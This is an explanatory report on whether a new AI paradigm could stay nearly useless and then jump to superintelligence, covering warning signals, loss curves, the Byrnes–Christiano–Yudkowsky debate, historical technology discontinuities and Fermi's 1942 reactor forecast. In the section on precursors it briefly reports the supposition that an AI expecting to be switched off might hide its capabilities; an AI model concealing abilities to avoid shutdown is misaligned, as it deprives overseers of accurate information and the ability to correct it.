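# Detecting AI research that shows little value until a sudden capability threshold

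## What does it mean for research to show little value until a threshold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research shows little value until a threshold if the systems it produces stay useless, or nearly so, through most of their development and then become very capable over a short final stretch of improvement. The possibility matters for AI safety and governance because governments, investors and the public learn about progress mostly from products, revenue, scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and very large training projects. Research that produced none of these until late would leave them little time to prepare.

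A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic way of learning. The dominant paradigm today is language models, programs that learn to continue text by imitating an enormous quantity of it. Some writers define paradigms more narrowly. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) uses "paradigm shift" to describe companies relying less on making models larger and more on letting them reason at length before they answer. Under the broader definition above, both approaches belong to the same paradigm.

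In an incremental paradigm, partial successes are already useful, so value rises with capability. Language models are an example, since people paid for versions that made frequent mistakes. A threshold paradigm would show little, though not necessarily zero, practical value until it was close to general competence, meaning the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that predicts such a paradigm, allows for toy demonstrations and "unsexy niche applications" before that point.

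A warning signal is anything observable before a jump in capability that raises an observer's estimate of the chance that the jump will happen. Lead time is the interval between the signal and the jump, and a false alarm is a signal that no jump follows. Even a real warning signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one of a hundred obscure research programmes will jump, and that a signal appears in that programme with 90% probability and in each of the others with 10%. On average, the signal appears in 0.9 programmes that jump and 9.9 that do not, so a programme that shows it has a one in twelve chance of jumping. That is about eight times the starting chance of 1%, but anyone who acted on the signal would still be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

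Waiting for stronger signs reduces false alarms but usually shortens the lead time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the general problem that policymakers who act early risk useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

### How developers train a network

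Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a strength called its weight. Numbers representing words or pixels enter the first layer, each layer combines and transforms them, and the last layer produces an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. A training algorithm then gives the network an example, measures how far its answer is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each such adjustment is called a training step, and a training run is a long series of these steps.

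The measure of error is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Call the probability that it gave to "chocolate" *p*. The contribution of that word to the loss is the negative natural logarithm of *p*, and the loss is the average over all *N* words in the text:

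loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 10%, the loss on that word is 2.30. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some writers call the loss log-perplexity. Developers compute the loss on text they kept out of the training material, so that a model can't do well just by memorising it.

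Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It grows with the size of the network and the number of training examples, and so does the cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending on that scale is hard to hide, which is one reason so many proposals for overseeing AI start from compute.

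Networks can learn by imitation or by reinforcement, and the difference affects how much they can do early on. In imitation learning, the network copies what people have done. Language models begin this way, in a stage called pretraining. Every word of every document gives the model a right answer to learn from, and a model that has absorbed only part of what people write can already produce some passable text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and becomes more likely to repeat it if it earns a reward. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the system isn't limited by human knowledge. But a beginner that never happens to earn a reward has nothing to learn from. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, began with random moves and had no human games to copy.

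Today's language models go through both stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes how reinforcement learning after pretraining teaches them to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage at all. Loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. 凤凰网's news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so ranking the two by loss alone would put the less capable model first.

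### Capability and commercial value

A method can improve steadily while earning nothing. Suppose a company sells a translation program that scores 80 out of 100 on a test that customers trust. Another group is developing a new method that starts at zero on the same test and gains one point a month. The two products would cost the same, and every customer buys the better one. The new method earns nothing for 79 months, draws level in month 80, and wins every customer in month 81, so its revenue jumps suddenly even though its score has risen at a constant rate.

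Observers who knew the test scores would have had more than six years' notice and could have predicted the month of the crossing by extending the line, but with only the sales figures they would have had no warning.

Chess is a real example. Players are ranked by Elo rating, and a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the game points. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year. In the eight years it takes to go from 800 points below a grandmaster to 400 below, its expected share rises from 1% to 9%, and the grandmaster has little reason to notice. In the eight years from 200 below to 200 above, its share rises from 24% to 76%. *step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on this effect, warns that people who set their expectations by the flat part of the curve mistake a slow approach for a wide margin.

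The ratings themselves rose fairly evenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 that was worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, though one in 2008 was worth four. Against human opponents the change looked abrupt all the same. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes an essay in which a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. (At the essay's own pace of 50 points a year, the rating formula gives about fifteen years for that swing. The round numbers are a little off, but the shape is right.)

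In real markets, the threshold in the translation example would be less sharp. A method that scores 60 may sell if it is much cheaper than its rival, or if it is the best at some part of the work. How many such openings remain depends on what the established product can do, and language models can now do a great deal. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that any successor to language models will struggle to attract attention or money until it does things that they cannot.

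Commercial value does not have to arrive all at once in an incremental paradigm either. Willison (2026) described the coding models of November 2025 as incrementally better in a way that tips across "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder programming problems. Each use can have its own threshold. The paradigm is incremental because these thresholds are spread out, so some customers are paying long before others have any reason to.

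A method can therefore look worthless either because its capability is flat or because its capability is improving but still below that of an established rival. If it is improving, anyone allowed to test the method can detect the improvement with an ordinary test. If it is flat, repeating that test will give the same poor score, so any warning of a later jump has to come from other evidence.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the unit of measurement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the common measures of AI capability do not have equal steps. A rise from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of beating someone on a maths test does not represent two equal gains in maths ability. The 80 points of the translation test have the same weakness. If the last few points are far harder to gain than the first few, a steady rise in points hides an accelerating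 rise in skill. Revenue has a natural unit, but it measures what customers will pay for, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice.

### Four scales on which progress can look sudden

Progress is sudden only relative to whatever runs along the horizontal axis, and arguments about AI use at least four different axes.

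Within a single training run, the axis is the number of training steps. A small network may fail on unseen problems for thousands of steps and then abruptly solve nearly all of them, which researchers call grokking. The network's size, design and training examples stay the same throughout.

When a curve compares models, the horizontal axis is size or training compute, and each point is a separate, finished model. A jump here means a larger model can do something a smaller one of the same design cannot. The jump need not be sudden in time, since the two models may have come out years apart.

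A third axis is research effort, measured in person-years. Designs change along it as people try ideas and keep the good ones. A jump on this axis means that a little extra research turns a poor design into an excellent one, whether or not the excellent one is larger.

The last axis is calendar time in the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a test proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a fairly gradual transition. The test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so "gradual" is relative. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. In the forecast it discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted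 by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

Evidence of a jump along one axis, such as model size, shows how sudden the change will be along another, such as calendar time, only if we know how the two are related, and often nobody does. Suppose that an ability appears between one model size and another sixteen times as large. The change takes four years if developers double the size of their models every year, but only one training run if a company buys sixteen times the computing power at once. An ability that improves smoothly across models, by the same modest amount with every tenfold increase in compute, can still surprise the world if somebody increases compute a thousandfold in one step. And a small network trained on a toy problem can make a sudden jump within minutes, with no effect on the economy.

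In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from what it did after pretraining. Evidence about how loss falls with size would have helped little in predicting that progress. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would come at which level of loss.

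### Who could see what, and how early

The same loss figures show how much the lead time depends on access to a developer's internal data. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own held-out code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. OpenAI's staff could follow the change as it happened, but outsiders received the numbers about nine months later.

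The figures were available then only because OpenAI chose to publish them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the decision took some thought, since the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share such data.

Outsiders could, however, buy and test the finished models, and their tests had shown a different acceleration long before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% speed-up in the growth of the index's best score to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss curve was still almost flat. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index based only on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. So even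 for the most closely watched products in the industry, the date of the warning depended on which measure was used and who had access to it.

A laboratory working on a threshold paradigm would have no product for outsiders to test, and perhaps no training run large enough for them to notice. Its researchers might see loss curves, internal test results, and failed or partly successful experiments. Its funders might see some of these, while a regulator, rival or journalist might see only a few published papers and the names of the people it hires. The question is which signals exist before the jump in capability, which of these observers can access them, and how much lead time each would have after allowing for false alarms.

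## Why might a new kind of AI go from useless to superhuman, and why might it not?

*Foom & Doom 1*, published by Steven Byrnes in 2025, makes the fullest case for expecting a threshold paradigm. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does. He believes that language models will never become generally intelligent, however much developers enlarge or refine them. He thinks some other paradigm will, and that it will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people do in essentially every field. He estimates that it will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but adds that nobody really knows.

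### From the cortex to superintelligence

Byrnes bases his argument on the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards the whole as a single learning algorithm that starts with random settings. Its design can't be enormously complicated, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. So some fairly simple algorithm can do all this, but nobody knows what it is. Neuroscientists have dozens of partial theories, but the simulations based on them have no practical use, and early work on a threshold paradigm would look much the same.

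The cortex shows that such an algorithm exists, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is very different from anything in use today. The neuroscientist Beren Millidge has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". A compact design may also take a long time to get right. In a reply to Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that today's models still took many years of research.

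Byrnes argues that early brain-like systems would remain toys because they would have to build their understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with Go. Language models start with an advantage because they get most of their ability from imitating human text. He gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having a grammatical language to copy. A language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. He argues that if a system can reach human understanding in this way, it can keep improving with little further research, because every obstacle to superintelligence that he can imagine would also have stopped it from using language or doing serious intellectual work.

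By the time such a system could win customers from language models, on Byrnes's account, its developers would have solved nearly everything.

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first results that look like a step towards general intelligence to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models in which the same gap takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, he allows up to two years, enough for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work, but also allows for no delay at all, since a single training run might pass both marks in the same week. He also estimates that training would need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this is about 2 × 10²². He imagines researchers using about ten data-centre chips and finishing a run in a couple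 of weeks.

With costs that low, the team would not need early revenue, and an engineer would achieve more by improving the system than by preparing a product. Byrnes therefore expects that superintelligence will probably arrive before anybody deploys the new paradigm, perhaps while its developers are still testing it. This argument does not depend on the system improving itself, although self-improvement could shorten the last stage of development.

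### Would a slightly worse version come first?

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for gradual progress. It argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If the powerful system could transform the world, the worse one could do nearly as much and would make its owners rich. Anyone who could raise a given sum to build the powerful system could have raised half as much six months earlier to build the worse one, and somebody would have done so for the profit. Christiano is less confident in this view than its reputation suggests, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

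For brain-like AI, the argument for gradual progress is that scale, speed and large numbers of copies can make up for a poor design, so a half-right system running in a large data centre should do valuable work before a fully right one runs on a few chips. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the paradigm do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He adds that once researchers understood the brain in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them with the details.

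Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck could be efficiency. An early version might already beat people at some tasks while needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. A comment under the essay estimates that a lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000. A thousand lifetimes would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or fifteen times the compute of GPT-4, and cost about $200 million. Only a few organisations could pay for such a run, and they would struggle to hide it. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations is less than a tenth of the comment's estimate for one lifetime and would cost about $13,000. So whether outsiders would have a large training run to notice depends largely on which view of efficiency is right.

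Greenblatt also expects developers to get useful results earlier by combining the new method with imitation or with language models themselves. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a module in her brain that made her repeat his words would hinder her learning. Byrnes agrees, though, that predicting what Bob would say helps. Neither has experimental evidence from brain-like AI, but developers already combine imitation with reinforcement learning in language models, to great effect, so they would surely try it here too.

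In a written debate in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the slightly worse version may well exist and still not matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. If *k* is 0.999, the population shrinks to about 1/150 of its starting size after 5,000 generations. If *k* is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the population instead grows about 150-fold.

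Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons, from the same debate, why precursors might have little visible effect on the economy. Regulators can take years to approve a self-driving car that already works, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its capabilities.

Yudkowsky's examples show that such thresholds occur, but finding out how often requires looking at the history of technology. Christiano's argument is most convincing when many developers are competing to sell partial versions to many kinds of customer, and less convincing when the developer is a small group that isn't trying to sell anything.

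### What the step from chimpanzees to humans shows

Both sides often cite human evolution, the one known case in which general intelligence arose. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with little notable effect, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who took over the planet. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Evolution selected the remaining machinery for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting abilities were general enough for humans to design nuclear power stations.

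Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. A chimpanzee gains little from a slight talent for engineering, so a simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at it could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales leap, but only because it hadn't done so earlier. AI developers do look for usefulness at every step, so they should make easy improvements as soon as they become available.

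Yudkowsky replies that a small addition to a chimpanzee's brain did open up a vast range of abilities, and that AI researchers might find something similar. He seems right that this is possible, since Christiano has explained why evolution could leap but has not shown that AI designs contain no small changes with large effects. In Christiano's account, constant testing for usefulness prevents surprises. The laboratory Byrnes has in mind would largely lack that testing, because it consists of a few people trying to make a theory of the cortex work, with no customers.

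Evolution also gives a reason to expect gradual progress. A commenter under Byrnes's essay noted that natural selection works by small local changes, so the human brain must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who added the parts in the same order should see gains all along. Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place. People who reverse-engineer a brain are also copying a finished machine, and have no particular reason to add its parts in the order they evolved.

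The timing is weak evidence at best. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced and concludes that the whole analogy deserves little weight.

### How soon could a new paradigm arrive and grow?

Many people who think general intelligence needs a new paradigm infer that it must be far away. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes the inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, and Alexander dates modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, from 2010. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its usual mathematical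 form, the chance that the wait ends within another *T* years is:

*T* / (*t* + *T*)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important idea within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, with *t* = 16, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. This method is crude because it ignores the state of research and the answer depends on which breakthroughs are counted. But it is enough to show that general intelligence could be near even if it needs a new paradigm.

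Alexander's remarks on compute are more directly relevant to lead time. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and anyone watching could see each larger model do more than the last. Now that the data centres exist, a leading laboratory that believed in a new idea could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. This would remove much of the warning that scaling up used to provide, even if Byrnes is wrong about how little compute the new paradigm would need.

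Even so, Alexander doesn't expect a jump, arguing that leading laboratories won't gamble on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, Alexander expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress to resume from the same place at the same rate. The claim about the rate is doubtful. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models drove the acceleration, and they were a much smaller change than a new paradigm would be.

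People also disagree about whether the new paradigm would then need years of refinement. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes addresses a popular account in which language models have improved through a long tail of better algorithms, worth many orders of magnitude in total. If every paradigm needs such a tail, outsiders should have years to watch a new one mature.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments on the main innovations explained less than a factor of 10. A survey of other innovations explained less than another factor of 10, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained. According to the team's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic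 Progress in AI*, most of the gains came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute.

Byrnes builds on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers size their models, total less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to a method's limit. In his July note, he adds that any long tail of later improvements comes from language models' reliance on data and compute, which brain-like AI would not share.

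That addition can't support the claim that brain-like AI will need little compute, because it assumes the claim is true. The same findings can also count against Byrnes. If the most valuable innovations only prove useful at large scale, a group with ten chips could have the right idea and not recognise it. Byrnes calls the comparison with language models weak evidence and says he has no experience of training them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the pattern as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how much is still to come.

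### The Riemann hypothesis

An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found a far better paradigm by now if one existed. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but offers a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. A million-dollar prize has not produced a proof, and Byrnes suspects that billions might not have done so either, though a proof might still look elegant in hindsight.

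On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the code and confirmed the proof the next day.

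Byrnes's logical point still holds. A proof existed throughout the 167 years in which nobody found one, so the failure to find it was poor evidence that none existed. His remark about elegance has less support so far. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, though a short proof may still be found. Companies did spend billions, but on general-purpose language models, one of which helped to solve the problem.

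The proof is harder to reconcile with what Byrnes expected of language models. In 2025 he thought they would remain research aids, like programming tools and Google, and never become autonomous researchers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude therefore contributed far more than Google does to a proof, but it didn't work autonomously. Byrnes also sets a different test for general intelligence, which is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A model running a business would have nothing like a proof checker to verify its decisions. The proof should reduce confidence in his claim that language models will never become autonomous researchers, but it doesn't refute it.

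Models that can contribute ideas of this quality to mathematics might also help discover a new threshold paradigm sooner. Each advance in language models also raises the standard that a new paradigm has to meet to compete, so it may stay commercially worthless for longer.

On 10 August, 102 days before the proof, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the function's zeros that obey it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that the effort took a day and a half, with Claude coordinating about 60 subagents. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

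The sceptical reading was mathematically reasonable, since even a bound of 100% would leave room for rare exceptions, so well-informed people had a respectable reason to discount the August result. But the result did give just over three months' warning of what AI might soon do.

### Where the two sides would bet differently

| Observation | Byrnes | Christiano and Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence | Two years at most, possibly days | Longer, with increasingly valuable systems along the way |
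| Hardware behind those first results | Perhaps ten data-centre chips | A very large cluster |
| Early brain-like methods combined with language models | Little or no gain over language models alone | Useful gains that continue existing trends |
| World economy beforehand | Much like today's | Output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one |

Most of these bets would be settled too late to warn anybody. Revenue from language models is available as evidence earlier, but it does little to show which side is right, because Byrnes also expects language models to become better, cheaper and far more widespread. Modest sales of a brain-like system wouldn't help much either, since he allows for profitable early uses in robotics.

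Attempts to combine the methods could provide evidence sooner. If components modelled on the cortex began to improve language models at ordinary commercial tasks, the new paradigm would be earning money while still incomplete, which would support Christiano's view. Repeated failures would support Byrnes's view only slightly, since a component might fail because it models the brain wrongly. A language model that built a billion-dollar company unaided would directly contradict Byrnes, but a far more efficient paradigm might still arrive without warning afterwards.

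## Have other technologies jumped without warning?

Yudkowsky's reactor shows that sudden thresholds exist, but not how common they are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology for jumps to get a rough starting estimate for AI. It listed inventions that might have caused one, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and offered a bounty for further suggestions. For each invention, it chose something measurable, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and collected the historical figures. By 2020 it had 38 trends in about 21 areas.

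AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years. It called a jump robust if its researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

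The search found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
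| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
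| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because somebody built something that nobody else thought was worth building, and they required no new discovery. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years.

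Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product than in its overall performance. Of 16 trends in features such as ship size, 11 had a large jump, compared with none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job. Six is a small number, but this is what Christiano's argument predicts, because when people pay for performance, somebody has a reason to improve it at every step. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

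The researchers looked for jumps, so the figure of 12 in 38 does not come from a fair sample. AI Impacts (2019) says in its notes on method that it followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The main page treats the result as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. The sizes of the jumps are also uncertain. The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13 if we assume that ship sizes were already following an accelerating curve, as British warship sizes seem to have done.

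### Jumps that somebody could have predicted

A large departure from a trend can still come with plenty of warning. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. As Grace explains, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had been able to cross. It could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but the record didn't change hands because none of them had the necessary range of about 1,600 miles. The first to cross did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes would have expected this jump, much as the test scores in the translation example would have revealed the month when the threshold was crossed.

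The ballistic missile of 1957 was a similar jump in speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it reaches about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace thinks people who watched rocket speeds rise could plausibly have predicted the jump.

The superconductor came with much less warning. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and a year later a related one worked at over 90. The first discovery was only slightly ahead of the temperature trend, but it showed that the theory did not cover this kind of material. That was the main warning, and it came about a year before the jump.

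Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 a year. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### How a chain reaction hides below its threshold

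When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split (fission), releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the uranium or are absorbed by other atoms, and some split further nuclei. On average, each neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, the same *k* as in Yudkowsky's example. When *k* is below 1, every chain dies out, although new chains keep starting because uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own.

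The total number of neutrons that descend from one of these starting neutrons, counting the starting neutron itself, is easy to work out. It leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. Call the total *M*:

*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kM* = *M* − 1. Rearranging gives, for any *k* below 1:

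*M* = 1/(1 − *k*)

Each starting neutron yields 2 neutrons in total when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Energy Department handbook, applies the formula to a source of 1,000 neutrons a second. The reactor settles at 2,500 neutrons a second when *k* is 0.6 and 71,400 when *k* is 0.986.

Even a hundredfold multiplication is worthless as a source of power, because the starting trickle is so small. But the inverse of *M* is 1 − *k*, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01 in the same three cases. If *k* rises steadily, the inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the reaction becomes self-sustaining. A plot of *M* stays low and then shoots upwards, but a physicist who plots the inverse can extend the line to see where it will reach zero.

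### Fermi's forecast in 1942

In the autumn of 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite bricks in layers and set lumps of uranium in many of them. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Each layer reduced the share of neutrons that escaped through the surface, so *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, rose as the pile grew.

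Every night the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning the physicists measured its radioactivity. This count would have risen somewhat even in a pile made of poor materials, because a bigger pile contains more uranium and loses fewer neutrons. If the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, the count would have grown in proportion to the square of the radius. The group therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count and plotted the result, which was a refinement of plotting the inverse of the count.

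The first three columns below are from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The last column shows where a straight line through each point and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers | Counts per minute | Radius² ÷ count | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
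| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 52.9 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi's group drew a curve through the plotted points and found that it reached zero at about the pile's 56th layer. The points bend slightly, so straight lines put the threshold too early, which is the safe direction. Even the crudest forecast, made with less than half the layers in place, was off by only eight or nine layers. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was finished.

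The builders stopped adding layers to the pile at layer 57. On 2 December they withdrew the last of the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips, and the reaction began to double about once a minute. With all the strips out, *k* was about 1.0006. They let the power reach half a watt before shutting the pile down. Fermi's formula for converting counts into power gives about three thousandths of a watt at layer 54, so the pile was useless just below the threshold and still of little use just above it. Ten days later the group ran it at 200 watts, and only the radiation outside the building kept them from going higher.

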